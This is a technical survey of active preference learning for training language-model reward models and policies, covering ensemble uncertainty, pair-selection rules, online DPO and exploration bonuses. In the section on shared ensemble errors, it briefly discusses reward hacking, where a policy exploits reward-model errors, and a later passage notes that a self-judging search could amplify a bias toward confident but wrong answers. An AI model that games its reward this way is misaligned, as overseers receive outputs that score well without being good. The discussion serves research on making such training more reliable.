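Randomly chosen comparisons are a poor test, because an answer about one prompt usually gives little information about another. *Dyadic sampling* makes the results depend on one another by repeating comparisons. The tester draws two comparisons at random, then repeatedly picks one of the two to build a longer list, so each usually appears several times. The tester then computes the joint loss over the list and averages it over many such lists.

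For example, suppose A beats B with probability 0.75, and a list contains five answers about this pair. One model predicts 0.5 with no epistemic uncertainty. In another, half the heads predict 0.75 and half predict 0.25. Both models have a marginal loss of 0.69, but the first has an expected joint loss of 3.47 and the second 3.24. A model that knew the true probability would have an expected joint loss of 2.81.

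Dwaracherla and colleagues used this test on their point-estimate model and their ten-head ensemble after training each on 40,000 comparisons. The marginal losses were similar, but the ensemble's dyadic joint loss was much lower, which supports the claim that disagreement among its heads was informative. The test is fairly modest, though, because a larger reward model simulated the raters and the researchers had also used dyadic loss to choose both models' learning rates. The language model that wrote the answers was never updated, so the result doesn't show how the ensemble would judge answers from a policy that training had changed.

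### Heads that converge

Adding heads to an ensemble does not help if they all learn the same function. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) tested this in models that make predictions through concepts people can understand. When all heads had the same dropout rate and adapter rank, their predictions converged and their disagreement became a weaker sign of uncertainty. Five heads with different settings did better than 15 with the same settings. These were not reward models, but the result suggests that an ensemble should not be judged by its size.

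Forcing members to disagree doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, added a reward for diversity when training next-token models, which predict the next piece of a text. Disagreement increased at every model size, but mainly because each member became less accurate, which largely cancelled the extra benefit of combining them. Fixed prior networks are more promising because the trainable networks can cancel them where there are data, so disagreement need not reduce accuracy on familiar answers.

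A learner can check why the heads are converging by tracking the spread of their predicted reward differences, separately for answers similar to those raters have judged and for unfamiliar answers. The spread should fall on familiar answers as comparisons accumulate. If it falls just as fast on unfamiliar answers, the heads are probably converging for some reason other than the comparison data.

### Errors that every head shares

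Heads with different weights can also make the same mistake. Suppose the backbone gives almost the same embedding to an answer with a genuine citation and to one with an invented citation. Every head and fixed prior network then gives the two answers almost the same score, whatever its weights. The ensemble appears certain that the answers are equally good, so a learner that selects comparisons by disagreement has no reason to send this pair to a rater.

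In the 2023 paper *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues warned that ensembles of reward models reduce but do not eliminate reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward model. Agreement among the members offers no protection if they all overrate the same kind of answer.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give a way to measure the error that is not reflected in disagreement between ensemble members. They subtract the loss that no model could avoid from the members' average loss. The remainder is the sum of the improvement from combining the members' predictions, which reflects their disagreement, and the excess loss of the combined prediction. If the members are 0.10 above the minimum on average and the combined prediction is 0.08 above it, disagreement accounts for only 0.02 of the error.

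They also measured how much less ensemble members disagree when they share part of their training. The experiments used small next-token models that started from the same partly trained model and then saw the remaining text in different orders. Members that separated halfway through training disagreed about 63% less than members trained independently from the start. By extrapolation, members that separated with only 10% of training left would disagree about 82% less. Pairs of adapters trained from a late checkpoint disagreed two to four times less still than pairs whose training updated every weight.

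These percentages don't apply directly to reward models, whose designers can raise disagreement by enlarging the prior networks. But larger prior networks only add variation among functions of the same embedding, and cannot restore a distinction the backbone has lost. Ensembles of adapters can vary the embedding somewhat, although they still share the same pretraining.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found a more encouraging trend with model size. As models grow, disagreement between ensemble members shrinks, but the error it misses shrinks faster, so disagreement accounts for a growing share of the total error. The estimate of that share depends on the unavoidable loss, which is uncertain. The trend also supports training ensemble members independently, which is the option that requires the most compute for a large language model.

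The 2026 DeepMind design reduces the problem differently, by training the backbone through the point-estimate head, so that the backbone can learn a missing distinction once raters' answers reveal it. The ensemble still does not represent uncertainty about the backbone, and Asghari and colleagues list modelling uncertainty deeper in the network as future work. Until then, finding errors that the ensemble's members share requires labels for pairs that were not chosen using the ensemble, such as human judgments of randomly selected pairs. On those pairs, a confidently wrong ensemble has a high loss even if its members all agree.

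## Choosing which language-model responses to compare

An ensemble of reward heads shows a learner which reward differences are still uncertain. To use this information with a language model, the learner repeats a loop:

1. Take a prompt and sample N candidate responses from the policy.
2. Apply a selection rule that picks two of them.
3. Ask a rater which of the two is better.
4. Update the reward model with the answer and, in some designs, update the policy too.

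Learners usually collect a batch of answers before each update. The rule for choosing a pair matters because 100 candidate responses form 4,950 pairs, and the rater judges only one of those pairs.

### Four selection rules

Dwaracherla and colleagues tested four rules in 2024. *Passive sampling*, the usual practice in RLHF, does not consult the reward model.

1. Sample one response from the policy.
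2. Sample another, and repeat until it differs from the first.

*Boltzmann sampling* uses a single reward model and favours responses with high predicted rewards.

1. Sample N responses and compute the reward r of each.
2. Give each response the weight e^(r/τ), where the temperature τ is a positive constant.
3. Draw two different responses with probabilities proportional to their weights.

At a very high temperature the weights are nearly equal, so the rule is close to passive sampling. At a very low temperature it almost always selects the two responses with the highest predicted rewards.

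*Infomax* needs an ensemble or another epistemic neural network.

1. Sample N responses, and draw M values of the epistemic index z, each of which selects one reward function.
2. For every pair of responses a and b and every z, compute the preference probability σ(r(a,z) − r(b,z)).
3. Compute the variance of this probability across the M values of z.
4. Show the pair with the largest variance.

The published pseudo-code for step 2 uses the raw rewards, r(a) / (r(a) + r(b)), and omits the exponentials of the Bradley-Terry model. With rewards of 2 and −2, the denominator is zero. The logistic form given here matches the loss Dwaracherla and colleagues used for training.

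*Double Thompson sampling* draws from the ensemble instead of from a table of Beta distributions.

1. Sample N responses.
2. Draw a value of z and take the response with the highest reward under it.
3. Draw another value of z and take the response with the highest reward under that one. Repeat until it differs from the first response.
4. If K draws in a row give the same response, choose the second one at random.

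Unlike the algorithm of Wu and Liu, this version never compares a response with itself and does not use confidence bounds to exclude options.

### An example with three responses

Suppose an ensemble of four heads gives three responses these rewards:

| Response | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| B | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| C | −2 | −2 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

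Heads 1 and 2 give A a probability of σ(4) = 0.982 of beating C, while heads 3 and 4 give it σ(0.6) = 0.646, so the sample variance is 0.038. For A against B, the probabilities are 0.599 and 0.401, with a variance of 0.013, and for B against C the variance is 0.020. Infomax picks A and C because that pair has the largest variance, although no head ranks C first. Double Thompson sampling picks A and B, because two heads rank A first, the other two rank B first, and the learner redraws until it has one head of each kind.

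If a single reward model predicted the mean rewards, Boltzmann sampling with τ = 1 would also show A and B in 87% of cases, but it would choose them because their rewards are high, regardless of how uncertain they are. Suppose the four heads score another response, D, as 0, 0, 0 and 3. Its mean is only 0.75, but head 4 ranks it first, so double Thompson sampling includes it in 58% of its pairs. Boltzmann sampling with τ = 0.1 would include it in about one in 24,000 pairs.

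Infomax's choice to compare A with C is informative in this ensemble because the heads that give C a low score also rank A first. If C wins, the probability that A is the best response falls from 50% to 5%, and if A wins, it rises to 60%. Comparing A with B would change that probability only to 60% or 40%.

The question does become wasteful if C's scores are −2, 1, −2 and 1 instead, so that a head's score for C is unrelated to how it ranks A and B. Infomax still selects a pair that includes C, with a variance of 0.029. Comparing A and C moves the probability that A is best only to 51% or 43%. How well infomax works therefore depends on whether learning about poor responses also gives information about good ones.

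### The 2024 experiment with a fixed policy

Dwaracherla and colleagues used Gemini Nano, a small Google model, to write 100 candidate responses to each prompt. They took the prompts from a public dataset of help requests collected by the AI company Anthropic. After every batch of 32 answers, they updated the reward model but not Gemini Nano.

A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro simulated the raters. It was trained on Anthropic's human preference data and correctly predicted about 75% of held-out human choices. Each simulated choice was sampled from the model's Bradley-Terry probabilities, so two choices for the same pair of responses would match only 62% of the time on average, about as often as two random raters would agree on a pair that splits raters 75 to 25.

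The researchers measured performance on 2,048 new prompts. For each one, the learned reward model chose the best of 100 responses, and the simulator compared that response with an ordinary one from Gemini Nano. They averaged the win rates over five runs.

Double Thompson sampling reached the highest win rate. Infomax did very well in the early batches but later fell far behind. Boltzmann sampling was the best of the rules that used a single reward model, but double Thompson sampling did much better. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match the performance that passive sampling reached after 30,000.

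One prompt illustrates why uncertainty helped. The simulator preferred one response to another 57.5% of the time. At times during training, the ensemble's average prediction favoured the wrong response, but its interval still included probabilities above one half for the better one, and its prediction was eventually correct. The learner that used Boltzmann sampling made the same kind of mistake and did not correct it.

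The tenfold saving may be partly due to how the learners stored their data. Each reward model trained on only the latest 3,200 answers. After 30,000 comparisons, the passive learner had discarded almost 90% of its answers, although they had already influenced its weights. A passive learner that kept all its data might have been a stronger baseline.

All the performance curves appeared to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute to the reward model's limited capacity. The fixed policy also limited performance, since even a perfect reward model could only choose among responses that Gemini Nano wrote.

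### The 2026 experiment with a changing policy

Asghari and colleagues used infomax to select pairs while updating both the reward model and the policy. They started from Gemma 9B, which is much larger than Gemini Nano, and had 200,000 training prompts on topics such as coding, mathematics and summarization. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the raters. They compared four training regimes:

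| Regime | Policy that writes the responses | Pair the rater sees | When the policy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Initial policy | Two random samples | After all choices are in |
| Periodic | Policy from the previous period | Two random samples | Retrained from its initial weights every 25,600 choices |
| Online | Current policy | Random two of 16 candidates | Every 64 choices |
| Information-directed | Current policy | Most uncertain of the 120 pairs | Every 64 choices |

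The last regime uses the variance across all 100 ensemble members. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which a rater has little reason to distinguish. The pair with the highest variance is "positive" and "Neutral".

In the online regimes, the policy learns from the reward model's predictions. Let p be the predicted probability that response Y beats response Y′. The update changes the policy's probability of writing Y in proportion to p − ½, so it raises the probability of likely winners and lowers that of likely losers. For each prompt, it does this in both orders for the pair the rater saw and for the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 candidates. Training then repeats this on new prompts, using only the reward model. A further term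 keeps the policy close to a moving average of its recent weights.

Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with an *affirmative nudge*, which adds a small positive constant ε to every signal:

signal for Y = p − ½ + ε.

Suppose p is 0.7. Without the nudge, the signals for the two responses are +0.20 and −0.20. With ε = 0.02, they are +0.22 and −0.18, so the policy becomes slightly more likely to write the kind of response it has just sampled. Asghari and colleagues also tried lowering the learning rate and returning to a policy from before the collapse, but both gave worse results than the nudge.

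They don't explain why the nudge works. One possible reason is that when training lowers the probability of a sampled response, it raises the probability of other text, which may be unlike anything the policy or the reward model has processed before. The nudge would counteract this drift by favouring the sampled responses.

### What the tenfold gain includes

Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. By then its policy had changed about 300 times, while all the responses used in offline training were generated with the policy's initial weights. The tenfold gain therefore combines the effects of online updating, including the nudge, and of choosing pairs by their variance.

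Comparing the online and information-directed regimes best isolates the effect of exploration. The information-directed regime also replaces the linear reward head with a small neural network, but that change did not improve the other regimes. Asghari and colleagues plot a separate curve for each regime and conclude that online learning and exploration both bring very large gains. However, they report the reduction in choices only for the two combined.

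In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a method that explored needed two to five times fewer comparisons than an online learner that sampled passively. If exploration saved as much in the 2026 experiment, online updating would account for a further factor of two to five. This is only a guess, because the two experiments used different models, tasks and update rules.

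The paper also claims a 1,000-fold gain, but this comes from extrapolating a fitted curve. For each of the two regimes, Asghari and colleagues fitted the win rate w after n choices with

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b),

where a and b are constants. They then estimated that information-directed exploration with one million choices would match offline training with one billion. A billion is 5,000 times the number of choices in the experiment. The gain would have to rise from ten at 20,000 choices to 1,000 at one million, which means growing slightly faster than the number of choices itself. The formula also assumes that both win rates keep approaching 100%. In the 2024 experiment, every curve appeared to level off, and a plateau in either curve would make the projection wrong.

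### Why infomax may suit one setting better than another

The 2026 results show that infomax can be part of a system that learns much faster than offline training. They don't show that infomax is now better than double Thompson sampling, which none of the four regimes used. Several differences between the experiments could explain why infomax seemed more useful in 2026, but neither paper tested them separately, so these explanations are conjecture.

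One is that the reward model was used differently. In 2024 it was used only to pick the best of 100 responses, and Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax fell behind because it kept gathering information that did not help identify the best response. In 2026 the policy also learned from the lowest-scoring candidate, so errors about poor responses could do more harm and were more useful to correct.

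The candidates differed too. Gemini Nano kept producing the same mix of good and bad responses, whereas a policy that improves should write fewer bad ones over time. Infomax could also pick the pair with the highest estimated variance out of 4,950, while 16 candidates give only 120 pairs. The number of heads may also have mattered. Ten heads give a noisy estimate of variance, so a rule that picks the largest of thousands of estimates tends to select pairs whose variance it has overestimated.

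Liu and colleagues provide some evidence for the importance of updating the policy. They trained language models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to write summaries, with a reward model in place of human raters. In most tests, they trained the policy with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which learns from comparisons without needing a separate reward model. They still trained an ensemble of reward heads to select the pairs, and compared three rules:

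- double Thompson sampling
- a rule that picks the pair with the most uncertain reward difference
- a hybrid that picks the first response by Thompson sampling and the second by the variance of its preference probability against the first.

Double Thompson sampling showed the best responses during training, and the uncertainty rule showed the worst. But when Liu and colleagues tested the resulting policies, the hybrid had improved the policy fastest, followed by the uncertainty rule and then double Thompson sampling. Their explanation is that double Thompson sampling tends to pair two similarly good responses, which explores less and gives DPO a weaker training signal.

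Their uncertainty rule differs slightly from infomax because it uses the variance of the reward difference instead of the variance of the preference probability. In the three-response example, the variance of the reward difference is 18 times as large for A and C as for A and B, while the variance of the probability is only about three times as large. The uncertainty rule therefore favors lopsided pairs more strongly than infomax does. The hybrid would also choose C in that example, after first picking A or B. The hybrid's advantage supports testing a strong response against an uncertain one when raters are paid and users don't see the comparisons.

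Liu and colleagues also tested a learner that, like the 2024 design, trained a reward model but left the policy unchanged. It stopped improving once its reward model converged.

### Pairs that help the reward model and pairs that help the policy

*ActiveUltraFeedback* compares selection rules for building a dataset that engineers can later use to train any model. Thirty open-weight language models responded to each prompt, and a language model judged the responses. The researchers then trained a policy with DPO and a separate reward model on each dataset. They tested the policies on mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat, and the reward models on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The table shows gains over the starting model for datasets built from the roughly 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts.

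| Rule | Mean gain of the policy | Gain of the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Infomax | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Fixed pair of a large and a small model | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Double reverse Thompson sampling pairs the best response under one posterior draw with the worst under another. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible difference in quality. With either rule, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced better policies than 60,000 comparisons of random pairs. Infomax and double Thompson sampling produced worse policies than random selection. Infomax produced slightly better reward models than random selection, but the difference was less than the 0.02 that the researchers consider significant.

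Double Thompson sampling found good responses, as intended, but the resulting pairs gave the policy little contrast to learn from. Much of the advantage of the two rules that seek large gaps came from the chat benchmark, where double reverse Thompson sampling gained 0.259, compared with 0.055 in mathematics. The ranking of the rules also depends on the training method. When the researchers replaced DPO with two related methods, random selection and double Thompson sampling did much better, though they needed large datasets.

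The poor result for infomax may not carry over to the version that Asghari and colleagues used. *ActiveUltraFeedback* puts a separate interval around the reward of each response, then picks the pair whose preference probability has the widest range. As in *RewardUQ*, separate intervals can make a pair look very uncertain even when every head predicts the same reward difference. The variance rule would give that pair a score of zero. The candidates in *ActiveUltraFeedback* also came from other models, so the policy had no influence on them.

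*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that the most informative pairs are near-ties. It aims to learn an accurate reward model from as few labels as possible. A close comparison adds more curvature to the logistic loss than a lopsided one, so it can provide more information about the reward. The same pair may not be good for training a policy.

Suppose every head gives C a reward of −2. All four heads then give A at least a 97% chance of beating C. Infomax drops C and compares A with B, whereas double reverse Thompson sampling still pairs C with A or B. That pair can give the policy a clear example of what to avoid, but the rater's answer adds almost no information. The fixed pair of a large and a small model is the extreme case, because it assumes that the large model's response is better and uses no rater. It produced the best policies in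 the table and by far the worst reward models.

A learner can therefore choose the pairs it trains the policy on separately from the pairs it asks raters about. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, Ji, He and Gu (2024) request a label only when the uncertainty about a pair exceeds a threshold, and otherwise use the model's own prediction as the label. In the modified example, the learner could train the policy on A and C without asking anyone, and ask a rater about A and B. A confident but wrong prediction can then become training data without any rater checking it.

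### Selection without an ensemble

Some methods use the policy itself to select pairs. DPO treats β ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) as the reward of response y to prompt x, where π is the current policy, π₀ is the policy before training and β is a constant. Active Preference Learning (APL), by Muldrew and colleagues, first picks the prompts on which the policy's responses are least predictable, then picks the pairs with the largest difference in this reward.

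A large difference in implicit reward does not measure epistemic uncertainty. If the implicit rewards of two responses differ by 3, the policy gives one response a 95% probability of winning. The comparison then has a weight of 0.05 in the DPO update if the answer agrees with that prediction and 0.95 if it does not. APL therefore learns a lot when the policy is confidently wrong and very little when it is right, but it does not estimate which case is likely.

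Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, compared APL with random selection. They trained four language models of up to 7 billion parameters on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions, and used several reward models and language models as judges. APL had no consistent advantage in win rate, and each cycle of selecting pairs and updating the policy took about 20 times as long as with random selection. Liu and colleagues had similarly found that APL clearly helped a model with 1 billion parameters but made almost no difference at 6.9 billion.

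APL did prevent some failures. When Oh and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for harmlessness, random selection reduced its average score on general benchmarks by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. APL kept the change below half a point with both judges. The results of random selection had standard deviations of 14 to 16 points across runs, which suggests that a few runs collapsed. The effect was much smaller for the stronger models.

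Win rates alone would not have shown these losses. With the weakest judge, some policies won more than 90% of comparisons even though their benchmark accuracy had fallen by more than ten points.

This is good evidence against using APL by default, but weaker evidence against rules that use an ensemble, which Oh and colleagues did not test. The extra computation also matters less when labels are expensive. Waiting 20 times as long is hard to justify when the judge is another model, but it could be worthwhile if it halved the number of expert opinions needed.

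*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) also selects pairs with the language model being trained, but uses it to estimate uncertainty. The paper criticises earlier methods with guarantees for either assuming a linear reward or not directly using the language model to collect data. Asghari and colleagues are more sceptical of training without a reward model. The best such method they could build improved on offline training but was not competitive with their online regime.

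A learner can also choose which prompts to ask about. In *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023) treat this as a contextual dueling bandit in which the learner picks both the context and the two responses, and they prove a polynomial bound on worst-case regret. Choosing prompts could save many labels when the prompts are repetitive. If the heads already agree about every response to a simple factual question, even the best pair for that prompt is a poor use of a rater's time. Asghari and colleagues went through their prompts in random order and list prompt selection as future work.

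### The lack of human raters

A model supplied the preferences in all the experiments with numerical results above. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) suggests why simulated feedback is so common. Researchers who work with people need a suitable interface, have to wait for answers and must deal with raters whose reliability varies. Simulation also lets researchers run several rules on the same prompts without paying for a new set of labels each time.

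In both DeepMind experiments, the simulator that supplied the training choices also judged the final policies. A high win rate therefore shows that the learner has matched the simulator's preferences, including any that people don't share. The simulators were much larger than the models trained on their choices, which made those choices harder to predict, but the choices still followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

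Two independent studies tested active selection, but neither replicated the 2026 experiment. *ActiveUltraFeedback* did not update a policy while collecting data, and Oh and colleagues did not use an ensemble. An exact replication would be difficult because Asghari and colleagues say they did not intend to give enough detail for others to reproduce their results.

### Duels at answer time

A language model can also use comparisons to improve its answer to a single question, without changing its weights. Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Duel-Evolve*, have the same model write candidate answers and judge them. After generating an initial set of candidates, the method repeats three steps:

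1. Fit a Bradley-Terry model to all comparisons so far, with one reward per candidate, and use a Laplace approximation to estimate the mean and standard deviation of each reward.
2. Draw a reward for each candidate from its normal distribution, pair the candidates with the highest draws, and ask the model which answer in each pair is better.
3. Select several strong candidates by Thompson sampling, show them to the model with their estimated rewards, and ask it to write improved answers.

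The method stops comparing a candidate once the upper end of its interval falls below the highest lower end of any candidate's interval. For example, if intervals extend two standard deviations on each side of the mean, a candidate with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3 has an upper end of 0.1. The method would drop it if another candidate had a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, because that candidate's interval starts at 0.4. When the budget runs out, the method returns the candidate with the highest mean.

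Karlekar and colleagues keep only the diagonal of the Hessian, which can make these intervals too narrow, as it can with linear rewards. To partly compensate, they make the interval width adjustable and include recent, uncertain candidates among those they show the model. They also have every pair judged twice, once in each order, and discard the comparison if the verdicts disagree.

On 150 multiple-choice questions from MathBench, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model using Duel-Evolve reached 94% accuracy. The paper reports a lead over the strongest alternative of 20 percentage points in one place and 22 in another. Accuracy rose from 57% to 90% in the first ten rounds, and most of the remaining 140 rounds brought no gain. On 99 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model using Duel-Evolve solved 37.4%, more than 12 points ahead of two other methods that refine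 answers repeatedly. The size of that lead is uncertain because it amounts to only about 12 problems.

These results don't isolate the benefit of double Thompson sampling. One baseline sampled many independent answers and chose among them with the same comparison procedure, so Duel-Evolve's higher score mainly reflects the benefit of writing improved answers. Duel-Evolve also used far more computation than answering once, writing 12 new candidates per round on MathBench and 40 on LiveCodeBench.

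More comparisons reduce random errors in the model's judgments but not consistent ones. Karlekar and colleagues warn that if the model's judgments favor confident answers over correct ones, the search will amplify that bias. In mathematics and programming, checking against correct answers can expose the problem afterwards. Summaries and dialogue have no such check, so a confident but poor answer could win every duel without anyone noticing.

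## Building exploration into the training of the policy

Infomax, double Thompson sampling and similar rules choose among responses that the policy has already written. If a good response has a one-in-a-million chance under the policy, a hundred candidates will almost never include it. Some methods therefore train the policy to write unfamiliar responses more often. Most of them use no separate reward model, an approach that Asghari and colleagues found less competitive in their tests.

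### A reward with a penalty

A policy trained only to maximise a learned reward can drift to responses that the reward overrates. RLHF therefore usually subtracts a penalty for leaving a *reference policy* π_ref, typically the model before preference training. For one prompt, the learner maximises

J(π) = (average of r(y) under π) − β KL(π‖π_ref).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, here the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses y drawn from π. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is the reference policy reweighted by exponentiated reward,

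π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms, which gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this for r in the objective gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The maximum is therefore at π = π*, and its value is β ln Z. For three responses, the formula gives these policies:

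| Response | Reward | Reference | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60% | 32% | 8% | 0.04% |
| B | 1 | 39% | 57% | 38% | 1.3% |
| C | 3 | 1% | 11% | 54% | 98.7% |

With a strong penalty, the best policy still writes C only 11% of the time. With a weak one, it writes almost nothing else.

### Fitting the policy without a reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses the same formula in reverse. Any policy π is the best policy for some reward, and the difference between two responses under that reward is

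r(y) − r(y′) = β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β ln(π(y′)/π_ref(y′)).

Z cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. In the column for β = 0.5, the formula gives a difference of 1 between B and A, as it should. DPO puts this difference into the Bradley-Terry model and adjusts the policy to minimise the logistic loss,

−ln σ(β ln[π(winner)/π_ref(winner)] − β ln[π(loser)/π_ref(loser)]).

As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the penalty is still present, because π_ref appears in the loss.

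Online DPO repeats this during training. In each round, it samples two responses from the current policy, gets a comparison of them, and refits the policy to all comparisons so far. Exploration is passive, since the learner discovers only what the policy happens to write. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, proved that this can fail even with only two possible responses. The reference policy in their proof almost never writes the better response, so the learner may get no comparisons that include it. If β is below about 0.087, there is such a reference policy for which every policy that online DPO produces in the first ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds may fall short of the best value by at least 1/8. The probability of this failure doesn't shrink as β does. The formula gives 259 rounds for β = 0.02 and 134,000 for β = 0.01.

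### Optimism as an extra term in the loss

When several reward functions fit the comparisons about equally well, an optimistic learner prefers the one with the highest achievable value. It therefore maximises the log-likelihood of the data plus α times this value, β ln Z, where α is a positive constant.

This bonus takes a simple form when the learner works directly with the policy. Comparisons cannot reveal a constant added to every reward, so suppose the average reward under the reference policy is zero. Averaging the formula for r(y) over reference responses then gives

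β ln Z = −β × average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over y drawn from π_ref.

Since π_ref is fixed, the learner can raise the promised value only by lowering the log-probability that π gives to reference responses. Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), the algorithm of Xie and colleagues, adds this to DPO:

1. Start with the reference policy.
2. For a new prompt, sample one response from the current policy and another, ỹ, from the reference policy.
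3. Ask a rater which is better, and store the answer.
4. Choose the policy that minimises the DPO loss over all stored comparisons plus α times the sum of ln π(ỹ) over all rounds.
5. Return to step 2.

Suppose the learner has compared A and B many times but has never seen C, and its policy gives them probabilities of 0.36, 0.63 and 0.01. Halving the first two and moving the freed probability to C gives 0.18, 0.315 and 0.505. The DPO loss is unchanged because it depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's. The extra term falls by 0.69α for every round in which the reference response was A or B, so the second policy has a lower XPO loss. The learner will then generate C about half the time, and if C loses, the DPO loss pushes its probability back down.

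The bonus does not depend on how good C is, so it would favour gibberish just as much. In this example, it also keeps growing as the probabilities of A and B approach zero. The learner therefore needs a small α or a limit on how far the policy can move. With a language model, what the policy writes instead of familiar responses also depends on how the network generalises.

Xie and colleagues treated each token, or piece of text, as a separate action. They proved that XPO finds a near-optimal policy even when the reference policy rarely writes good responses, if the problem meets certain exploration conditions. Two other papers from May 2024 proposed similar bonuses but analysed each response as a single choice.

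*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO, 2024) gives the value term a positive sign to produce optimism when the learner can collect new comparisons, and a negative sign to produce pessimism when the dataset is fixed and the learner cannot check whether an untested response is as good as it looks. According to Xie and colleagues, VPO's online guarantee covers only linear rewards and, unlike theirs, depends exponentially on the penalty parameter.

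*Self-Exploring Language Models* (SELM, 2024) starts from a two-level problem. The outer level fits a reward with an added optimism term, and the inner level finds the best policy for that reward. Solving the inner level and substituting the result into the outer level leaves a single loss for the policy. Xie and colleagues note that SELM has no guarantee on the number of comparisons it needs.

The 2024 experiments are now mainly of historical interest. SELM improved Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B on chat benchmarks, and XPO matched versions of DPO while using significantly fewer comparisons, in an evaluation that Xie and colleagues call preliminary.

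### Why the bounds grew exponentially with the reward range

The guarantees for XPO and VPO grow exponentially with R, the largest possible difference in reward. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen et al., 2025) traces this to one step in the proofs. Comparisons limit the error in predicted win probabilities, but regret depends on errors in reward. Converting the first into the second requires dividing by the slope of the logistic function, which brings in the curvature constant.

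Chen and colleagues argue that this is a weakness of the algorithms as well as of the proofs. XPO always takes its second response from the reference policy, so as the current policy improves, it wins nearly every comparison. Suppose a reference response has reward 0, the current policy's response has reward 6 and the best response has reward 8. The current policy's response beats the reference response with probability 0.9975, and the best response does so with probability 0.9997. Each would need about 2,500 comparisons with the reference response for the difference in their win rates to reach two standard errors. If the two were compared directly, the best response would win 88% of the time, and a handful of comparisons would usually show that it is better.

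Their solution measures *preference regret*. This is the chance that the best response beats an opponent's response, minus the chance that the current policy's response does. The opponent, called the sampler, stays fixed for a while. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, works in intervals:

1. Use the reference policy as the first sampler.
2. In each round, compare a response from the current policy with one from the sampler.
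3. Update the policy with the DPO loss and a bonus for a high predicted win rate against the sampler.
4. At the end of the interval, make a random mixture of the policies from that interval the new sampler, and start again from the reference policy.

If a response's reward exceeds the sampler's by at most 1, its shortfall in reward is at most 20R times its shortfall in win probability, so the exponential factor disappears. A poor sampler doesn't meet this condition at first. But if the best response beats it almost every time, a policy with low preference regret must beat it well over half the time, and is therefore better by a fixed amount. About R intervals are enough to make the sampler good.

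The number of comparisons needed grows with R⁷/ε², where ε is the permitted shortfall. For a range of 10, R⁷ is ten million and the squared curvature constant is 485 million. For a range of 5, R⁷ is the larger of the two, at 78,000 compared with about 23,000. This comparison omits other constants, but the new bound seems to help only when the range is large. The main proof also assumes that win probabilities are linear in known features and that β shrinks faster than 1/√T over T rounds.

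Computing the bonus requires fresh responses from the policy at every training step, which was too slow in practice, so Chen and colleagues kept only the part that lowers the probability of the sampler's responses. The simplified bonus is close to XPO's, except that a logistic function keeps it between 0 and 1. They suspect that it encourages long answers, because a longer response usually has a lower probability. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark with a language model as judge, average response length was 2,257 after DPO, 2,346 after XPO and 2,358 after SE-POPO.

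They also tested the choice of opponent with iterative DPO. After three iterations, the policy's win rate was 91.2% when both training responses came from the latest policy and 89.4% when one came from the reference policy. This fits the argument about easy wins, although two of the average rewards in the accompanying table seem to be swapped.

### A bonus that depends on past comparisons

DEPO, introduced in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), measures which kinds of response the learner has already compared, which XPO and SE-POPO do not. It averages the frozen reference model's last-layer outputs over a response and compresses the result to 512 features. For each pair, it computes an uncertainty b, the confidence width from MaxInP multiplied by a scale factor. DEPO adds b to the predicted reward difference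 inside SE-POPO's win-rate bonus, so the bonus is larger for responses that differ from the sampler's in ways that earlier comparisons covered poorly.

The regret bound still grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. With d features, its exploration term is d√T in general and √(dT/γ) when the sampled pairs vary by at least γ in every direction. The second form is never smaller than the first, although Zhang and colleagues present it as an improvement. They assume that the feature difference of a pair has length at most 1, so γ is at most 1/d and √(dT/γ) is at least d√T.

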